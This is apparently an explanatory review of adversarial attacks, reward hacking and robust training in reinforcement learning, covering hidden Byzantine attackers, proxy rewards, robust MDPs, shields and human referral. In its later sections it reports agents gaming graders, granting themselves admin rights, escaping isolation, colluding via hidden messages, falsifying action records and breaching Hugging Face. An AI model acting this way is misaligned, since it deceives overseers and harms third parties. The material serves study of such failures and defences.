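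A defender who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely estimates p as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless days. After 100 such days, the estimate is low enough that the defender stops supervising. A supplier who planned an attack from the beginning only has to wait until then, and loses almost nothing by waiting.

The error is to treat each day as an independent draw from a fixed rate. Harmless days are evidence against a careless or impatient attacker, but an honest supplier and a patient attacker would both produce 100 of them with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between those two unchanged. If they are the only possibilities, a 2% suspicion on the first day is still 2% on the hundredth.

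### What observed play cannot reveal

Sun and Wang (2026) formalize this problem in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. "Byzantine" describes a compromised team member that keeps working as if nothing were wrong. In their model, a central policy announces an action for every member. The compromised members see the plan and can secretly replace their own actions. The policy observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not what the compromised members did.

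Let W(π) be a policy's expected return if they do their worst, v* the highest such return that any policy can achieve, and m the expected return under the attackers' actual behaviour. Over K episodes:

Σ (v* − W(π)) = Σ (v* − m) + Σ (m − W(π))

The left-hand side is the security regret, which measures how vulnerable the policies in use were. The first sum on the right is the return regret, which measures how much they lost. The last sum is the response gap, the further damage the attackers could have done but didn't.

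For example, a defender might have two recovery plans, X and Y, that both rely on a machine an intruder controls. In world 1 the intruder can wreck only plan Y, and in world 2 it can wreck only plan X. The defender doesn't know which world it is in. A successful recovery scores 1 and a failed one 0.

| Plan | Intruder cooperates | Intruder sabotages, world 1 | Intruder sabotages, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
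| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the intruder cooperates for 100 recoveries, all of them succeed whichever plan the defender uses, and the return regret is zero. But a defender who always chooses X has a security regret of zero in world 1 and 100 in world 2. Choosing the plan by coin toss each time gives a security regret of 50 in both worlds. No learning rule can guarantee less than 50, because the two worlds produce identical records.

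Sun and Wang prove more generally that, for any learning algorithm, there are two such worlds in which the records are identical and the return regret is zero, but the expected security regret is at least K/2 in one of them. This holds even if the algorithm knows which member is compromised.

The result changes if the attackers always choose the most damaging attack against the policy in use. The response gap is then zero, and the security regret of Sun and Wang's algorithm grows roughly with √K, so the average vulnerability per episode shrinks towards zero. Sun and Wang give no efficient method for a planning step that the algorithm relies on. Still, the result shows that the learner gets the evidence it needs to resist these attackers from the attacks themselves, which is why attackers who hold back can leave the policy as vulnerable as it was at the start.

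The theorem limits only what a policy can learn from its ordinary record. Engineers could stage the sabotage on a test copy of the network to find out which plan survives, which they can't learn from a year of operation without a serious incident.

### Do real attackers have this much access?

One could object that these experiments give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Gleave and colleagues allowed unlimited access to the victim's actions, and Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's neural network on any position. An intruder can't practise an attack millions of times against a hospital's live defences without anyone noticing. Go is easy to simulate because its rules are public and exact, but an intruder who wanted to train offline would need a good simulation of someone else's computer network.

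The objection is strong for a policy built for one organisation and kept private, but much weaker for a commercial product, because an attacker can buy a copy, freeze it and practise against it unobserved. The attack may not need much computing power either. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary in about eight hours on four processor cores. The cyclic attack on KataGo took far more computation, roughly 2,200 days' work for a single V100 graphics processor, but the people who later copied the strategy needed only to study it.

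Newer methods relax only some of these requirements. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train an attacker that knows nothing about the victim's network or the environment's dynamics, using language models to write rewards suited to the victim's weaknesses. Their attacker still sees everything the victim observes, which few intruders could. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a policy plays badly without training an attacker. This reduces the computation needed, but an outsider would still need access to the policy to run the search.

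The number of attempts an attacker gets may matter more than its access. The unmodified cyclic adversary beat Leela Zero in only 6.1% of games. If each attempt were independent and the defender never changed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one win after 11 games and a 96% chance after 50. A Go player can try again without penalty, but an intruder whose first attempt fails may lose access to the network. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, which would also make earlier attempts less useful to them. The operator would need a way to detect failed attacks, because the updates would have to follow those as well as successful ones.

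## What happens when the reward leaves out what matters?

A policy can also fail without an opponent, in the conditions it was trained for, if its reward omits something its designers care about. Suppose the designers of the server's defender want fewer intrusions but can't count them directly. They deduct one point for every alert instead, because a compromised server raises an alert in 80% of hours and a clean one in only 10%. But if the policy can switch the detector off, it gets the highest possible reward by doing so, since there are then no alerts. Without alerts nobody restores the server, so an intruder will almost certainly be inside within a week, and each hour after that adds a loss of 20.

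The alert count is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which would capture everything the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. Unlike goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking requires a faulty reward.

### When can a policy game its reward?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

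J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic scores a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second robot. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never scores the worse of two robots higher, provided that each robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

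The proxy is no longer safe once robots can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions of how often the policy takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so. Small random changes to a policy can shift those frequencies in any feasible direction, so in all other cases some shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only nearly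 optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but checking a proxy against the list requires the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any claim that a simplified reward is safe by construction, but it doesn't predict how often hacking will happen or how much harm it will do.

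### More capable policies, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured this in four simulated tasks: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced a consideration with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained policies on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

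Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

A clear case is a motorway with a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, slowing the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

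In the COVID-19 task, the proxy reward left out political backlash against restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before any visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest.

Making the network larger did not always do harm. In one Riverraid task, Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards.

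The abrupt changes are the most worrying result for anyone who tests a small version of a system before building a large one, because the small version may give no warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On one traffic task, a detector gave a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 89% of the time. On the COVID-19 task, the same detector did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

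### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

One might expect hacking only where a proxy has little to do with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found it even where the two were strongly correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain this by asking whose behaviour the correlation describes. Designers usually have some ordinary way of acting in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. A good proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy:

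J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. An operator would ask whether the new policy is worse than the current one, and this definition is closer to that question.

For the server, hours without alerts correlate with hours without a compromise at about 0.45 while the detector runs. Once the policy switches the detector off, every hour is free of alerts, so the correlation disappears.

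The obvious remedy is to penalise a policy for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting change in true reward:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often each state-action pair occurs. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's frequency for each pair, minus 1, averaged over what the new policy does.

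If human operators switch the detector off for maintenance in 1% of hours, a policy that always switches it off has a ratio of 100 and a χ² of 99. The proxy gain from having no alerts is about 0.4 standard deviations, while the square-root term is about 8.9, so a policy trained to maximise the right-hand side would leave the detector on.

The table shows, for each of five tasks, the median true reward over five training runs. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The standard penalty, which developers use when training chatbots, compares the probabilities of individual actions.

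| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Standard penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies optimised for the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. Comparing individual actions can miss this failure. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

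The χ² penalty beat the base policy in all five tasks, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement possible with the true reward. A policy that must stay close to current practice can't improve on it by much. The table also overstates how well each penalty would work in real use, because it shows each one at its best strength, which designers can't identify without the true reward.

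The glucose task also shows that the choice of "true reward" can be a matter of opinion. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true reward and the price of insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues do the reverse, with a patient in mind who can't afford the safest treatment. They put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Neither choice is a technical error, and people who design rewards for sepsis treatment face a similar choice.

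### Why better information doesn't help

A hybrid system keeps learning about threats, but its observations of intruders change only its beliefs, so they cannot correct a bad reward. More accurate beliefs make the system better at earning whatever reward it has.

Suppose engineers restore the server after every alert, and the policy decides only whether the detector runs. The designers have noticed that a penalty on alerts rewards switching the detector off, so they deduct 1 for every alert and 0.3 for every hour the detector is off. If the policy is based only on the average compromise rate, it leaves the detector on, because the expected 0.135 alerts an hour carry a smaller penalty than the 0.3 for switching it off. The true loss is 0.875 an hour, as before.

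Suppose the policy has a perfect intelligence feed that reveals each compromise as it happens. A compromised hour produces an average of 0.8 alerts if the detector stays on, so switching it off increases the expected reward despite the 0.3 penalty.

| | Proxy penalty per hour | True cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No feed, detector always on | 0.135 | 0.875 |
| Perfect feed, alert-counting reward | 0.110 | 1.475 |
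| Perfect feed, correct reward | – | 0.40 |

The informed policy disables the detector in exactly the hours when an intruder is present. A policy with the same feed and two actions, but the correct reward, would run the detector only in those hours and cut the true cost by more than half.

Pan and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the COVID-19 task. When they increased random testing, which gave the policy more accurate information about the epidemic, the policy's proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

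### Treating the written reward as evidence

Bayesian inference can still help if the designers treat the true reward itself as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take the reward that the designers wrote as a clue to what they want. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment they have in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true reward:

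P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, expressed as a set of weights on features such as alerts. φ is the average amount of each feature that the written reward produces in training, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β represents how skilled the designers are at writing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward they could have written.

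In the server's training simulator, the detector can't be switched off. The designers could penalise either alerts or restorations. Over 100 hours, penalising alerts leads to 10 alerts and 10 restorations, while penalising restorations leads to 80 alerts and no restorations. They choose to penalise alerts. With β at 0.1, consider three things they might really want:

| True reward | Prior | Belief after seeing the written reward | Value of 100 hours with detector on | Value of 100 hours with detector off |
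|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per alert | 0.60 | 0.77 | −10 | 0 |
| −1 per alert, −0.5 per hour with the detector off | 0.10 | 0.13 | −10 | −50 |
| −1 per restoration | 0.30 | 0.10 | −10 | 0 |

The candidate that favours few restorations loses probability, because a designer who wanted that would probably have written the other reward. The candidates that penalise alerts stay at odds of six to one, because they would have led to the same behaviour in a simulator where the detector always runs. The written reward therefore gives the system no evidence about whether it may switch the detector off.

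The system still needs a cautious way to act on that uncertainty. Switching the detector off has an average value of −6.4, compared with −10 for leaving it on, so a system that maximised the average would switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the plan with the best worst case over a sample of plausible rewards. The worst case is −50 with the detector off and −10 with it on, so the detector stays on.

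"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, while the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten to include in the reward. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions of the task, but did less well when it first had to classify each patch of ground as a known type of terrain.

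Like any Bayesian method, inverse reward design can't find the true reward if the prior rules it out. It also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the system ask the designers in such cases.

A more serious problem arises if the policy already games its reward during training and nobody notices. Inverse reward design assumes that behaviour in training was roughly what the designers wanted, so it would treat the gaming as evidence that they wanted it.

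### Combining several reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. An ensemble contains several reward models trained separately. The reward is then the lowest of their scores, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

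Suppose three reward models each give an honest answer 5 points. A nonsensical answer that exploits a quirk of one model scores 9, 4 and 3. It beats the honest answer if the ensemble uses the average score, 5.3, but loses if it uses the lowest, 3. If all three models had learned from the same data to favor longer answers, a padded answer might score 8, 7 and 8. The ensemble would then prefer the padded answer whether it used the average or the lowest score.

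Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that cautious ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and that adding a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it in their tests. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles beat single reward models but did not eliminate hacking, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members' training differed from the earliest stage onward than when it differed only in the final stage.

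A better reward model has a similar limit. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their chatbot task because it was more robust than the small one that served as the proxy. They did not train a policy on it directly, because with enough optimisation a policy could game that model too.

### Language-model agents that cheat

A language-model agent can run programs, edit files and search the web, so it has many more ways to earn a reward than a chatbot does. Developers often use an automatic grader to check the agent's result and assign the reward.

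In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes two examples from its own training. One agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a flaw that let it read the hidden copy, and submitted that copy. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp through an interface that could not set the time. It gave itself administrator access and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a positive reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

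OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one of those runs. Inverse reward design would not have corrected the cheating, because it took place in training.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The benchmark includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible.

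The two main accounts are OpenAI's report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked with its staff on the investigation. The accounts agree on the main events:

- On July 8, agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.
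- Agents exploited a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. On July 10, they found Hugging Face users' passwords or access keys that were already exposed online.
- On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files. Others then ran programs on those servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, which ended on July 13.
- The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20.

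Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were already passing messages through the server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

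The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal, since they made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What were the agents trying to achieve?

The accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

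Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce a correct one for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with that record, and broke into Hugging Face hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. As far as METR could tell, the scorer never checked the records for cheating, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

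METR's explanation fits the attack itself better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. OpenAI's explanation may still be right about the first days, when agents asked one another for evaluation material stored on Hugging Face. Both explanations rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully show what caused their behaviour. METR also had to use AI systems, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the records, which were very long and numbered about 1,300.

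The cause of the behaviour is even less certain. OpenAI's view that training had rewarded cheating is plausible, and its examples show how that could happen. However, METR did not investigate the training, so the evidence comes from OpenAI alone. A rise in cheating during training could also have other causes, such as the model getting better at finding opportunities to cheat.

The agents' pursuit of their own reward does not explain everything they did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, to help the others learn about the scorer. OpenAI suggests that this cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool and benefited from doing so.

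After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't show that the underlying model stopped pursuing a high score by other means.

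## What can robust training and runtime safeguards guarantee?

Designers can make a policy safer with external safeguards, such as the instructions and supporting software that apparently made OpenAI's model safer in ChatGPT. They can also train a policy from the start for conditions worse than they expect. Several methods of both kinds come with mathematical guarantees, but even a correctly proven guarantee may not hold if a new threat makes one of the proof's assumptions false.

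### The robust Bellman equation

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation that the best worst-case return over an ambiguity set satisfies in each state:

V(s) = max over π of min over P of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], summed over actions a and next states s′

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the maximum in the ordinary one. The minimum represents an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the worst transition probabilities P in the ambiguity set. To solve the equation, a computer starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the new V. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.99, about 690 rounds are enough to cut the error to a thousandth of its starting value.

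For a single hour on the server, the future term drops out, leaving only the immediate costs. Suppose the ambiguity set contains both the known attacker, whom the detector catches 80% of the time, and the quiet attacker, who triggers no more alerts than a clean server.

| Rule | Cost against the known attacker | Cost against the quiet attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore after an alert | 0.875 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
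| Never restore | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robust choice is never to restore. Mixing the rules doesn't help, since acting on half the alerts would still have a worst-case cost of 1.20.

The cautious defender ignores its own detector because every alert is noise against the quiet attacker, and restoring a server in response to noise adds to the cost. Ignoring the alerts raises the hourly cost by 0.125, or 14%, if the defender faces the known attacker, and lowers it by 0.40 if it faces the quiet one. A defender who minimised the average cost would ignore the alerts only if the quiet attacker had a probability above 0.24. The worst-case calculation does not use that probability, so it gives the same answer whether the quiet attacker is nearly certain or very unlikely.

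### Nature's separate choices

The robust Bellman equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which treats the worst case in each state as independent of the worst cases in other states. Without any such assumption, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating the answer is also NP-hard.

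Rectangular sets make the problem solvable, but they also let nature combine features that no real attacker has. Suppose a fast attacker compromises the server in 15% of hours but is noisy, so the detector catches it 80% of the time, while a slow attacker succeeds in only 5% of hours and raises no extra alerts. The compromise rate applies to a clean server and the detection rate to a compromised one, so a rectangular set lets nature choose the worse value of each, a 15% compromise rate with no extra alerts.

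| Rule | Fast and noisy | Slow and quiet | Fast and quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore after an alert | 1.625 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| Never restore | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

If only the first two attackers exist, acting on alerts is clearly the better robust choice, with a worst case of 1.625 against 3.00. Adding the third column reverses the decision because of an attacker nobody believes in. (The equation is for policies that see the true state, which this defender can't, but choosing the two rates separately does the same harm here.)

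*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes two forms of the assumption. In the stronger form, (s, a)-rectangularity, nature chooses after seeing the policy's action. In the weaker form, s-rectangularity, nature must choose before seeing the action, which generally leads to less conservative policies.

The defender who can inspect only one of two servers each night cannot guarantee a success rate above zero if the intruder sees which server is inspected and then attacks the other. If the intruder must commit first, the defender can guarantee a success rate of 0.5 by tossing a coin. Robust policies for the weaker form may therefore have to act at random, whereas *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that the stronger form always has a best policy that doesn't. Grand-Clément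 points out that random choices can be difficult to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare. A hospital might reasonably accept a more conservative policy to avoid choosing treatments at random.

Rectangularity also doesn't guarantee that the best policy can rely on the current state alone when designers add a separate safety limit, such as a contract that allows ten restorations a week. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example with a rectangular set in which the best policy must also track how much of its allowance it has used.

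### Who chooses the ambiguity set?

A robust policy's guarantee covers only the models in its ambiguity set, which someone has to choose. On the server, that choice almost entirely determines what the policy can guarantee.

Which policy is robust depends on the range of rates the engineer considers plausible. At a compromise rate of 0.05, acting on alerts beats never restoring the server as long as the detection rate is above 0.63. The robust policy is therefore to act on alerts if the engineer sets the lowest plausible detection rate at 0.65, but never to restore if the engineer sets it at 0.60. If the engineer allows detection rates down to 0.1 and also compromise rates up to 0.30, never restoring could cost 6.0 an hour and acting on alerts 5.9, so the robust policy is to restore the server every hour, at a cost of 5.0.

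Designers often estimate a model from data and include every model within a fixed distance δ of it, rather than listing the possibilities one by one. The distance is commonly measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This makes the mathematics easier, but δ has no obvious meaning to an operator. For the set to include the quiet attacker, δ has to be about 1.15. The same δ applied to the compromise rate would allow it to rise from 0.05 to 0.60 an hour. Designers can use a different δ for each state, but then they have to justify each value.

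A set of this kind also leaves out any outcome that has zero probability under the estimated model, however large δ is, and this is the most serious limit on robust training as a defence against new threats. If restoring has always worked in the data, the estimated probability that it fails is zero, and no Kullback-Leibler set around that estimate will include an attacker who has corrupted the clean copy. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) make this exclusion a condition of their method and warn that without it the amount of data needed can grow exponentially.

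A policy can also be robust to errors in its own actions. A drone's motors may not do exactly what the policy commands, either because of wind or because someone has interfered with them. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a second critic that estimates the return if an adversary shifts every action by up to ε in the most harmful direction:

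Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the lowest Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ), for shifts δ up to ε)

Training then weights ordinary performance by ω and performance under this adversary by 1 − ω. The two aims sometimes require conflicting changes to the policy, in which case the method removes the conflicting part of each change. Nie and colleagues report that the method improves robustness and maintains ordinary performance. The guarantee covers small errors on every step, so it would not help if one motor stopped altogether.

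### How much data does robust training need?

Robust training requires the learner to prepare for worlds it hasn't seen using data from the one it has. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, calculate how much data this takes when the learner has a simulator and can test any action in any state as often as it likes. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of simulated transitions needed is roughly:

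(number of states) × (number of actions) / [ (1 − γ)³ × ε² ]

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. With eight servers, nine actions, γ = 0.99 and ε set to 1% of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 2.3 billion transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A very small δ adds almost nothing to the number of transitions needed for learning, but the number rises quickly as δ grows. Some problems need at least 11 times as many transitions as ordinary learning when δ is 0.1, and at least 270 times as many when δ is 1. Rare events increase the number further, because the worst-case shift can make them common. If the rarest possible transition has a probability of one in a million and δ is 1, learning needs at least 10,000 times as many transitions.

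Oddly, extreme caution takes little data. Once δ exceeds the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest transition, the worst case can make any possible outcome certain. The learner then has to identify only which outcomes can happen, not how often they do. With p at 0.05, this takes about 46,000 transitions for the eight servers. But the resulting policy treats every possible bad outcome as certain, which few operators would want.

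These figures assume a simulator that can jump straight to any state. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to reach each state through its own actions. This is difficult because states that rarely occur in training, such as a network with five compromised machines, may become critical later.

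He and colleagues measure this by the supremal visitation ratio, which compares how often a state occurs in the worst-case world with how often it occurs in the training world. If a state occurs in one in 10,000 training episodes but would occur in one in ten after the worst allowed change, the ratio is 1,000. They prove that regret over K episodes grows at least in proportion to the square root of the product of K and the ratio. A learner facing a ratio of 1,000 therefore needs about 1,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret as it would with a ratio of 1. If nothing limits the ratio, learning can become exponentially hard.

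In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) claim to avoid this ratio without structural assumptions. This appears to conflict with the lower bound from He and colleagues, which is supposed to hold for any learning algorithm. One reason for doubt is that the hard example behind Ghosh, Atia and Wang's own lower bound for one type of set sends the learner to the critical state half the time, so it doesn't involve a rarely visited state. Their upper bound for Kullback-Leibler sets also contains a factor of e^(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. This factor is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps.

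Their algorithm performed much better in experiments than this bound suggests. It had lower worst-case regret than both a standard learner and the method from He and colleagues. However, the experiments used a coin-betting game and Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross a small grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. Both are far simpler than a hospital or a computer network, and the theory gives little reason to expect that scaling the algorithm to such settings would be easy.

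### Shields

A runtime safeguard leaves the policy alone and restricts what it can do. The strictest kind is a shield, which checks each proposed action against a formal rule and blocks those that could break it. Suppose an organisation has two login servers, A and B, and the rule is that at least one must always be running. For each action, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule over the next few steps:

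h(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × min over a′ of h(s′, a′), summed over next states s′

The value of h is 1 once both servers are down, and 0 if the last step passes without that happening. The shield blocks any action whose h is above a limit, for example 0.05.

Restoring A takes it offline for an hour. The shield allows the restoration if B has a 0.02 chance of failing in that hour, but blocks it if heavy traffic raises that chance to 0.20. An intruder on A then stays for another hour, which carries a penalty of 20. An intruder who knows the rule could therefore flood B with traffic to make the shield block the restoration of A.

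This calculation relies on the transition function T. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its approach with probabilistic shields, which require knowledge of the true model. If A and B have an undetected dependence on the same storage system, the 0.02 figure is wrong, because an attack on that system takes both down.

A shield can enforce simpler rules with less knowledge. For example, a shield that forbids wiping any disk without a backup only has to check whether a backup exists. However, it works only if the policy can't wipe the disk without going through the shield. OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed in this way because the package server gave them another route to the internet.

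### Switching to a simpler controller

Another safeguard uses a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse completely, and switches to it before the learned policy reaches a situation the backup can't handle. The hard part is deciding when to switch.

Suppose a learned policy flies a drone at up to 10 metres per second, and the backup controller does nothing except brake, slowing the drone by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from full speed takes:

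v² / 2b = 100 / 10 = 10 metres

If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone may travel another 5 metres before the brakes come on. The monitor should therefore switch to braking whenever an obstacle is within 15 metres. With this rule, the drone will stop in time however badly the learned policy behaves, so the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the policy.

The assumption is about the drone and its sensors rather than the policy. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs nearly 22 metres to stop, so after switching at 15 metres it hits the obstacle at more than 6 m/s. An attacker who makes the obstacle appear 3 metres further away causes a crash at about 5.5 m/s. Certificates for observations don't help much here, since they usually cover changes much smaller than 3 metres.

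Engineers can allow for the wind by switching to the backup at 22 metres, but the drone then brakes for obstacles it could easily have flown around. In a crowded airspace the backup might be in control most of the time, which would leave little reason to train a policy. Some settings also have no safe fallback. A drone can hover and a server can go offline, but a patient in septic shock still needs treatment while the system waits for a doctor.

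### Referring unfamiliar cases to a person

A third safeguard measures how much each input differs from the training data and refers the most unusual ones to a person. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a model of the threat. Whether it is practical often depends on how many false alarms it produces.

Suppose an automated network defender makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them in conditions absent from its training. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones would refer about 509 decisions a day to human reviewers, and only nine of those would be unfamiliar cases. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 42 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers who see 500 false alarms for every nine real ones also tend to start approving everything.

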